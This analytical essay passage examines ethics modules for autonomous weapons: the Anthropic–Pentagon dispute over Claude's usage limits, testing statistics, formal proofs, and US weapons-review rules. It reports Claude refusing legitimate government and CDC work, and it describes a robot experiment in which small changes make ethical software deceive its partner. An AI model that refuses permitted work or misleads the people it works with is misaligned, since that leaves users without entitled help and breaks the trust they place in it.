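| Filter | Only if it uses written rules; a learned filter gives a score | Whoever runs the filter | The filter blocks or records the request |
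| Contract | Yes | Both parties, by agreement | Nothing, until the supplier finds out |

Suppose a contractor connects a language model to an armed drone and sends it five pictures with the question "Which of these vehicles is most likely to be carrying ammunition?" An officer might read the answer and think it over, or the drone might fire at whichever vehicle the model names. The question is the same in both cases, so neither training nor a filter that reads the same text can reliably distinguish the two uses. A contract can forbid the second use, but someone would have to tell the supplier it was happening.

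Models trained to refuse certain requests also refuse work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, reports from the court record that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. An analyst studying an intercepted message about an ambush can't use a model that avoids violent text. Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to handle more of this work.

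### What Anthropic and the Pentagon asked for

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the department were already looser than its public terms. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development. They prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans.

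That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

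The department objected to a supplier deciding whether Claude could be used for autonomous weapons, but did not argue that it needed Claude for them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. The phrase "all lawful uses" would not have had the same effect as the ban on autonomous warfare, because the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons allows them under certain conditions.

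Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let someone sabotage government systems, or use a different law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as dangerous and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He said that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, but that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely.

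More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He formalized the designation on 3 March under two separate laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, saying they were "very close".

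### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), no American company had publicly received the label under the first law before Anthropic.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The law in the case applies to an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for believing that Anthropic would do either. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She did not order the department to use Claude, and stressed that it was free to choose its supplier.

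The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government two to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the second law, passed in 2018, to cover anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good motives. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" requires deception and that Congress did not mean to reach a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself.

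The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other federal agencies remain free to use it (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse expected the court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Neither court had to decide whether language models should be used in autonomous weapons.

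### Was it about the contract or the model?

The dispute began with the contract but also concerned Claude Gov's refusals. The negotiators exchanged draft clauses, and the usage limits they fought over existed only as written terms. The refusals that PJ Media lists from the record concern intelligence work, so they don't show that Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse tasks for autonomous weapons.

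When the government had to explain why a disagreement over terms made Anthropic a security risk, it argued that the company could change how its model behaved. Michael warned in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has it, and the government did not dispute this. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might train new limits into a later model without telling anyone, regardless of what the contract said. Lin pointed out that if this was the fear, signing the contract would not have removed it.

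The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the argument about new versions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a model, and the department can't keep using old models that are, in the majority's phrase, "trapped in amber". RedState reports that Judge Katsas, who wrote the opinion, considered such manipulation a certainty because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. But in rejecting the free-speech claim, the same judges held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. So in their opinion, the training created the legal risk, and the department acted on it because Anthropic refused to sign.

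This argument would have been much shorter if Claude's limits had been written rules. An officer who received a new version of Arkin's governor could compare its list of rules with the old one line by line. The department can only check a new language model by sending it requests and examining the answers. Before each deployment, it tests the model with prompts that resemble real tasks and compares the answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests should catch a model that refuses threat assessments in general, but they could easily miss one that refuses only in a rare situation nobody thought to include. The Pentagon's worry is reasonable to that extent, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

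The majority's reading could also affect makers of ethics modules. A company that sold a governor and kept the right to change its prohibitions could deny the weapon's function much as the judges described. If the armed force controlled the rules instead, the maker would be less likely to receive the label, but the public would lose an outside check on what the rules permit.

### A company's veto or a commander's decision

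Supporters of supplier limits can argue that soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and that officers planning a crime have to allow for this. Amodei has argued that if AI makes the decisions, no person is left to object. An air force that replaced a thousand pilots with copies of one model would lose a thousand people who might refuse to bomb a crowd. Training the model to refuse would restore some of that resistance, and officials who wanted the crowd bombed could not simply delete it. A limit set by the supplier would also partly answer Matthias's suspicion of armies that program their own morality, although the supplier has its own interests.

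A more modest and probably stronger argument is that engineers who have watched a model fail thousands of times may know better than a general what it can't do. Similarly, a manufacturer can say that a bridge will carry ten tonnes without taking over the army's transport decisions. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from IHRB, an organisation that works on business and human rights, defends the limit in similar terms. It argues that these systems misidentify objects and behave unpredictably in complex surroundings, and that a human being has to remain responsible for the use of lethal force.

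The government's best argument is also about responsibility. An officer who orders an unlawful attack can face a court martial, and a president who starts a foolish war can lose an election. Anthropic's executives are unelected and would not stand trial if soldiers died because a model refused a lawful request. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that commanders can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The limits might also grow. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).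 A supplier that controls a model's training could also loosen the limits in the next model if its executives wanted to.

Both arguments are good, but they apply to different kinds of limit. A ban on autonomous warfare that the supplier announces before the sale requires an officer, not Anthropic, to choose which trucks to attack, which is what people who worry about accountable commanders should want. The ban does prevent the department from handing that choice to Claude, but the department can buy another model.

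Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. If that is accurate, an employee in San Francisco might have decided whether a base could use Claude to defend itself against a swarm of drones two minutes away, which would put the company in the chain of command. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, so this procedure seems to be what Michael meant by an "approval role". A refusal discovered only in the middle of an operation would be worse, because the commander couldn't call anyone to contest it.

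A supplier's limit also gives only partial protection, because it binds only that company's model, and Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. A model banned from autonomous warfare can still contribute to killing. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report that the Pentagon was still using Claude in March to support its bombing campaign in Iran. If a model proposed targets and an operator approved each within seconds, this might comply with the contract's ban, even though operators often defer to software. To secure meaningful human control, a supplier would also have to specify how much time and information the operator gets, and have some way to find out whether the customer complied.

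### What a correct answer about the law of war is worth

A language model that can correctly answer questions about the law of war seems well suited to be an ethics module. Engineers could describe the proposed attack to it in ordinary words, without first turning the law into formulas as Arkin's group did. They could test it by counting how many legal questions it answers correctly.

For the earlier example of the medics with the stretcher, an examiner might write, "Three medics are loading a wounded soldier into a truck. May a drone attack them?" A capable model should answer no and give the right reasons. But the examiner has already done the hardest part by writing "medics" and "wounded", because the drone's camera shows only four warm shapes and something long.

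A commander may learn little from the examination, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model recognises 80% of protected groups in the camera's pictures, applies the law correctly to 98% of those it recognises, and approves an attack on every group it fails to recognise. Out of 100 protected groups, it would spare about 78. Perfect legal knowledge would raise that to 80, whereas raising recognition to 90% would raise it to 88. A ministry that chose between models by their examination results would be comparing their legal knowledge, which matters less in this example than recognition. In the simulation with the white quadcopter, for instance, the models disagreed about what the drone was, which legal training would not have settled.

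Examiners also need to ask each question more than once, because a language model may answer differently when someone rewords a request, and often when someone simply repeats it. Arkin's governor, by contrast, gives the same answer every time it receives the same statements. If a language model correctly refused an unlawful request 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 300 such requests would be about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real errors come in clusters, so this figure is only a rough guide, but an examiner who asked each question once would see a score of 99% and might be satisfied.

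Writing an answer also differs from acting on it. In an examination, a model only has to answer the legal question it is given. During an operation, a model acting as an agent might have forty possible targets, a faulty map and an order to finish before dawn, and it would have to check without being asked whether the group by the truck is protected. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed that the risk of a model departing from its makers' intentions is greater when it acts with little or no supervision. A useful test would therefore simulate whole operations, hide some protected people among the targets, and count the attacks that the model proposes or permits. Officers should get the same pictures and deadline, so that the results show whether the model does better than they do.

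The armed force would also have to repeat the test for every new version. The supplier trains a replacement instead of editing a rule, so a version that corrects how the model handles intercepted messages may also change how it treats a man with his hands up. Nobody can check for this by reading what the supplier altered.

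## What tests, proofs and legal reviews can show

An armed force can gather three kinds of evidence about a weapon's ethics module before putting the weapon into service. A formal proof shows that the program follows its rules, given the information it receives. Trials show how the weapon behaved in conditions the testers chose. A weapons review, a state's legal examination of a new weapon, establishes whether that state's forces could use it lawfully. An official who has all three may still not know how often the weapon would attack civilians in a particular town.

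### A robot, a hole and two people

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, proved several properties of the consequence engine, the Bristol software that simulates a robot's options and picks the one safest for people. They rewrote the engine to examine it with a model checker, a tool that checks everything a program could do, not just a sample.

A model checker can finish only if the number of possible situations is limited, so the researchers used a tiny world of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, a robot and two simulated humans. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could save a human by getting there first.

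The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its own goal. It could not confirm that the humans stayed out of the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person in danger. The researchers did prove the narrower claim that if the robot believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to him, it never came to believe he had fallen in. A further calculation showed that one human never fell in, while the other fell in about 72% of the time.

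The engine followed its rules throughout, but the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, before it could detect that anyone was in danger. From there it could not reach the second human. Because the engine looks only one action ahead, it could not reject a harmless move that would leave it with bad options later. Similarly, an armed boat guarding a harbour could make a series of moves that each satisfied the rules and still end up where every shot at an incoming drone would drop wreckage on a ferry.

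Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, and the checker went through all 65,536 cases. The engine chose an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action. This is a strong result about the engine's choices, but it does not show whether the predictions were right. In the original experiment with small physical robots, the machine saved at least one of two "humans" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, rates that nobody could have worked out from the proof.

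Engineers could prove a similar theorem about Arkin's governor, that it never permits an attack while an active prohibition is true according to its list of statements. The theorem would hold even if the aircraft bombed a clinic that its software had labelled a warehouse. The proof would still be useful, because a checker could have found the flaw in the published override logic, which may let a weapon fire when the operator's input and the governor's output are both to hold fire. A tester might have tried that combination only by luck.

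Software that recognises people is much harder to prove correct. To prove that it never mistakes a wounded man for a fighter, somebody would first have to define a wounded man in terms of pixels. An armed force therefore has to rely mainly on trials to check this software.

### Three hundred trials without a violation

Suppose testers put the module through 300 trials and it never permits an unlawful attack. If its true rate of violations were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1% this comes to about 5%. The testers can therefore rule out rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out 1% itself. A handy approximation covers other numbers of trials:

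highest rate compatible with n clean trials ≈ 3 / n

The last column of the table applies that rate to an invented war in which the module decides on 2,000 attacks:

| Trials without a violation | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Violations in 2,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 200 |
| 300 | about 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 0.2 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but 300 trials without a violation do not show that there will be none in the war. If a trained crew broke the law in one decision out of 1,000 (another invented figure), testers would need about 3,000 trials without a violation to show that the module was no worse.

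A single violation in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the testers would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no second violation, to bring it back to 1%. If they fixed the fault, they would have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the war. If 290 of the 300 trials took place in a desert and 10 in a town, the absence of violations in the town is compatible with a violation rate there of up to 26%. Repeating one scene in slightly different light adds little evidence, because a program that handles the first version correctly will probably handle the others too. A trial tests restraint only if the weapon has an opportunity to act unlawfully. Testers also have to count the lawful attacks that the module permits, because otherwise a module that blocked every attack would get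 a perfect score.

A fault that appears in one scene out of 10,000 would hardly matter if the scenes came up by chance, but an enemy who discovered it could set up that scene every day. Testers therefore need people whose job is to trick the weapon. If those people fail, no simple formula can convert that result into an estimate of how often the weapon will fail.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

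Even a thousand trials may reveal little if they are all easy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme aims to develop benchmarks for the "ethical difficulty" of military situations and for how ready an autonomous system is to handle them. The intended users are the people who test weapons for the armed forces, and a group of advisers on ethics, law and society guides the work.

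DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The contractors explore different theoretical approaches and build prototype software that generates many variations of a scenario, from easy to difficult. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." The agency stresses that the programme builds no weapons and designs no algorithms for autonomous systems.

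In the convoy and taxi scenario from Arkin's demonstration, for example, such software could move the taxi closer to the trucks, put a family in it, add fog, or make the convoy more important. These changes test different abilities, because fog makes the taxi harder to see and a family makes the attack harder to judge. If a single score combined the two, a weapon with an excellent camera could do well on difficult scenarios without being any better at moral judgment. Testers would need to score perception and moral judgment separately, and moral judgment would be hard to score because experienced officers disagree about close cases.

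Generated scenarios would let testers run a million trials instead of 300. By the formula above, a million clean trials would limit the rate of violations to 0.0003%, but only for the kinds of scenarios the generator can produce. If its programmers never thought to include a funeral procession on a road, for example, the trials would not test how the software handles one.

DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a "key facet" of the programme. Measuring this is sensible because a weapon that departs from its commander's intent is dangerous, but it is a poor measure of ethics on its own, since a commander may intend something unlawful. Three of the contractors belong to groups that sell weapons, so they have an interest in how future tests are scored. DARPA's promise to make the work public and the tools open is a good safeguard, because outsiders could check the scenarios for bias.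 But manufacturers could train their software on an open benchmark, so testers would have to keep some scenarios secret.

In 2025 Brazil proposed using an ethics standard from the IEEE, an international association of engineers, in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. IEEE ethics standards such as IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describe a process for finding out what the people affected by a design value and turning the answers into technical requirements. An inspector could check whether a manufacturer had followed such a process, and the records would help investigators after an unlawful attack. But two manufacturers could follow the same process and produce weapons that behaved very differently, so each weapon would still need trials.

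### What lawyers review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States don't have to publish the results, and no international body checks them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews.

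A rifle passes a legal review easily because an army can use it lawfully, even though soldiers have committed murders with rifles. An autonomous weapon is harder to review because it takes over part of what the soldier does. The lawyer has to know how well it distinguishes a farmer from an insurgent, and so depends on the engineers' trials. If the engineers tested the weapon only in the desert, the lawyer has no basis for approving its use in a town. A good review would therefore attach conditions, such as "only against warships, and only in the open sea". Even a correct review would not prevent unlawful use if a commander ignored those conditions.

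In the United States, Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds a review by senior officials to the one by lawyers. Many autonomous weapons have to pass it twice:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
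| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine allow it |
| Tests | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

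The directive doesn't require an ethics module, prohibit any particular weapon or set a maximum rate of unlawful attacks. Michael Horowitz, who directed the responsible Pentagon office in 2023, also said that it prohibits no particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. Under the directive, officials should reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which doesn't mean eliminating the risk by never firing. The directive assigns the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

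Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The most important exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects, such as a gun that shoots down rockets. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. As the directive is worded, this waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it. Congress included a provision on autonomous weapons waivers in the defence act for 2026, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation.

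The rules may change soon. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 90 days ended on 3 September. In July, Tan (2026) argued for a limited update of the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. CSIS wants the definitions to cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even if it runs far from any drone or missile. That would be useful for ethics modules, because a module on a headquarters server could influence more attacks than one inside a single drone.

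### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

Testing requirements have little effect without staff to carry them out. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions and approves the test plans for major programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a cut in the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* takes these figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing has since partly recovered.

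The GAO also found gaps in the department's testing policies and made 13 recommendations, as *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports. In October 2026 it published a survey of ten officials, each responsible for a different military AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

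- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said that the requirements for their project were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The staffing shortage is more worrying. The office that teaches the department about these principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

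Deadlines are also shorter, at least for counter-drone weapons. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of these weapons within ten days of the lawyers receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. The ten-day limit applies "generally", and the memo does not authorise violations of the law, according to the summary in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department issued the corrected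 copy in November.

Ten days may well be enough for a gun that shoots at small drones over a base. Sharing test results also makes sense, because testing the same gun twice in the same conditions wastes time. This approach would be risky for weapons that have to recognise people, because they can perform very differently from one town to the next. A busy official who must explain refusals also has a reason to approve, much as the operator has a reason to agree with the module if that is safer for his career.

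The Pentagon is also changing who runs the tests. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Hegseth created the project on 30 September to prepare a command for autonomous warfare, and a joint task force is to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. People who use weapons know things that outside testers miss, but an organisation that has promised to deploy a weapon will find it hard to fail that weapon in a test.

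MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the forces buy in large numbers. Combat is more realistic than any simulation, but it is a poor way to measure violations because often nobody establishes afterwards who the dead were. The Ukrainian unit that reportedly sent out ten autonomous drones without video could not have counted surrenders. A module that saved civilians by blocking attacks might also lose such a competition to a weapon that hit more targets.

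### How an approved module could mislead

Critics fear that an ethics module would give officials more confidence in a weapon than the evidence supports. This could happen in several ways.

The name "ethical governor" suggests that the weapon will behave ethically, but the software checks a list of conditions. An official who would question it if it were called an "attack filter" might not question the same software under this name.

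An official could also read a proof as a promise about the world, and could easily summarise a theorem about the module's list of statements as "We have proved that the module never permits an attack on a hospital". The theorem covers only hospitals that the module has recognised, and most of the risk is that it will fail to recognise one. William Fleischman brought software-engineering practice into the debate in *Just Say "No!" to Lethal Autonomous Robotic Weapons* (2015), which criticises the ethical governor among other proposals. Engineers are used to programs that fail even though every part passed its tests. In Arkin's design, for example, a correct governor and a working override switch could together release a weapon that should not have been released.

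Someone may also change the settings after approval. Suppose officials approve a drone that needs 95% certainty before it treats a man as a combatant. After an ambush, a commander lowers the threshold to 90%. The program and its certificate are unchanged, but the trials no longer show how the weapon will behave. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review when the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what officials approved. It is unclear whether changing one number in a settings file would count. The question would come up regularly with Arkin's governor, because planners are supposed to load new rules of engagement for each mission.

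The directive also requires protection against tampering, but it requires tests to confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon rapidly. Armed forces need that speed to correct dangerous behaviour, though it also lets them make unwise changes more quickly. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* explains that NSPM-11 calls for contract clauses that stop any company or adversary from disabling or materially modifying a system. NSPM-11 addresses only outsiders, so the armed force itself remains free to make changes.

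Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that a small change may be enough to make ethical reasoning software harmful. They built a small humanoid robot that helped its partner make the right choice in a simple game. After a trivial modification, the robot competed with its partner, and after another it misled the partner. The robot had to work out its partner's goal in order to help, and the same ability made it effective at causing harm. They still favour ethical robots, but they conclude that engineers can't prevent misuse by themselves and that such robots will increase the risks without governance backed by legislation.

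The experiment convincingly shows what is possible with a robot that scores outcomes. It applies less directly to Arkin's governor, which can only permit or block what the controller proposes. Someone who disabled the governor would have an ordinary unrestrained weapon, no more capable than before. The danger is that the paperwork would still describe the weapon as restrained. Vanderelst and Winfield mention a robot that confirms its rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails, though they doubt that this would stop a determined designer. Such a check would be more useful against carelessness. An armed force could verify before every launch that the module and its settings match the version that officials approved.

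All of this explains how an ethics module could mislead officials, but it doesn't show that one has. The robot experiment included no regulators. The GAO's survey found officials who had not aligned their projects with the department's principles, which suggests neglect rather than the misplaced trust that critics predict. The British doctrine note of 2011 comes closer to such evidence, but the ministry wanted a demonstration that the software assessed the law appropriately, and the note did not approve any actual weapon.

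Some experimental evidence makes the false-assurance argument plausible. When Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test at West Point, cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often if they heard that the aid had been extensively tested. But the cadets were identifying aircraft, not deciding whether to buy a weapon, and the members of the public in the comparison hardly reacted. Researchers could test the claim about officials fairly cheaply by giving procurement officers identical trial results, calling the software an "ethical governor" for half of them and an "attack filter" for the rest, and asking each group where it would allow the weapon. Until somebody does this, the argument should be presented as a reasonable prediction rather than an established effect.

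### Rules that an auditor can read

Supporters of explicit rules can argue that some of the criticism helps their case, because it shows that faults in such rules are easier to find. Arkin's published papers show that his governor tries the most destructive weapon before the safer ones, and that its table sets no upper limit on civilian deaths for the most important targets. Those faults are serious, but engineers can correct them once a reader has pointed them out. If a neural network had learned the same behavior from examples, an auditor might discover it only after hundreds of trials, if at all.

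Auditors can check the software's rules by reading them, but this doesn't show how often the software mistakes a shepherd for a fighter. They may spend their time on the rules because those are easy to read, while most of the deaths come from errors in the target-recognition software. They would do better to start with trials of the complete weapon and then use the rules to find out why it failed.

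Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants to put this kind of evidence at the centre of the debate. In 2019 she proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. People make bad decisions under pressure and with poor information, so she thinks it is more important for them to certify the weapon properly than to watch each attack. Testers have a real advantage over an operator with ten seconds and a blurred picture, because they can take months and compare the weapon with trained crews.

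But certification won't satisfy anyone who believes a human must make each decision to kill, because testers only judge how a weapon performs across many situations. Cummings's proposal also needs testers who are numerous and independent enough to reject a weapon their superiors want, which is harder to count on after the 2025 cuts.

To avoid the misunderstandings described above, a certificate would have to be quite narrow. It would state the software version, the thresholds and tables, the places and targets the testers covered, and the highest violation rate the trials could not rule out. It would lapse when any of these changed. A commander who wanted to take the drone from the desert into a town would have no certificate for the town, and would have to ask for new trials or leave the drone behind.

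## How an ethics module affects the decision to deploy

Even if a drone has a valid certificate for the town, someone still has to decide whether to send it there. An armed force decides separately whether to develop an autonomous weapon, whether to field it, and whether to send it on a mission. An ethics module could influence all three decisions, and it could influence the first before anyone has written the software.

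A promise to add an ethics module may help an autonomous weapon get funding years before the module exists. If a member of parliament asks what will stop a drone that hunts for artillery by itself from bombing a school, the defence minister can answer that engineers will add such a module. A diplomat can use the same promise to oppose a treaty, by arguing that a ban would end research that might make these weapons safer.

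Officials deciding whether to deploy a weapon can examine the installed ethics module and its test results, so a promise about the module is not enough. They might approve a weapon they would otherwise have rejected if the module did well, or decide against deployment if it did badly.

An ethics module could have its greatest effect on whether a mission takes place. Suppose a commander is considering an attack on a village held by a dozen fighters. Without a drone, he might send infantry, or he might decide the village isn't worth the civilian deaths. If he has a drone whose ethics module he trusts to spare civilians, he may attack in either case. The module may save lives if the drone replaces infantry he would have sent. But if he would have left the village alone, any civilians the drone kills by mistake would otherwise have survived.

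### If the robot does better, delay costs lives

Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if a robot did better than soldiers, deploying it would save civilians, and armies might even have a "moral imperative" to do so. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's call, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for precision-guided weapons in cities. He finds it contradictory that the same organisation wants to ban autonomous weapons before research has shown whether they would protect civilians better.

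Invented numbers can illustrate the argument for deployment. If soldiers wrongfully kill 10 people in every 100 attacks and a robot would wrongfully kill 5, an army that makes 1,000 attacks in a year without the robot wrongfully kills 50 more people than it would have with it. On these assumptions, waiting is more dangerous than deploying the robot, although opponents of deployment often present waiting as the safe choice.

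Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, adds that such software could decide when *not* to fire, for example in a cruise missile that responds to what it detects at the target. Some experts think that weapons should in future be required to have AI, because an ordinary shell falls without detecting what it will hit (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). This is the most convincing version of the humanitarian case, since the army would have fired the missile anyway and the software can only call off the strike.

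The United States made a broader case at the Geneva talks in a 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits. It argued that autonomous functions could make munitions destroy or deactivate themselves, improve estimates of a strike's effects, and reduce the need for troops to return fire immediately in self-defence. Some of these benefits require no ethical reasoning by the weapon. For example, a simple timer can deactivate a mine after a month so that it doesn't harm a child who steps on it later.

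Arkin is more cautious about deployment than his opponents sometimes suggest. He has supported a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and he would accept a ban if the technology proved unable to reduce civilian casualties. In 2015 he wanted the moratorium to cover development as well as deployment. In the same article he asks for a "robust research agenda", which is hard to reconcile with that moratorium unless the research stops short of building a weapon. He would also limit robots to narrow tasks, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, and have them work alongside soldiers, with human overrides. He would use them in intense wars between states but not in counterinsurgencies, so that they encounter as few civilians as possible.

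These restrictions make the robots safer by keeping them where there are few civilians to kill by mistake, but they also weaken the argument for using them, because there are fewer civilians to save. Arkin's main evidence of human misconduct comes from American troops in Iraq, who were fighting a counterinsurgency, and he would keep the robots out of that kind of war.

### Tonkens's response

In his response to Arkin, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens sympathises with Arkin's motives and agrees that anyone who builds such machines ought to program them to behave ethically. But he doubts that anyone yet knows whether the machines could behave better than people. He also points out that people will go on committing wrongs as long as they take part in wars, especially when automated warfare creates new and complicated moral problems for them.

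This second point applies to Arkin's plan, in which soldiers and robots fight side by side. At a checkpoint, a robot without fear can wait until a car is close enough to see the family inside, but the soldier behind the robot may still shoot. Arkin hopes that soldiers will behave better if a robot might report them, which is possible but untested.

Tonkens's most important objection is to Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers. Even if robots behaved better than soldiers in some ways and situations, a war with robots wouldn't necessarily be more ethical overall than a war without them. Nor would robots necessarily be the best way to prevent soldiers' crimes. Better training is one alternative, and the American brigade in Iraq that discussed film scenes provides some evidence for it. Arkin himself mentions another, software that gives soldiers ethical advice during combat.

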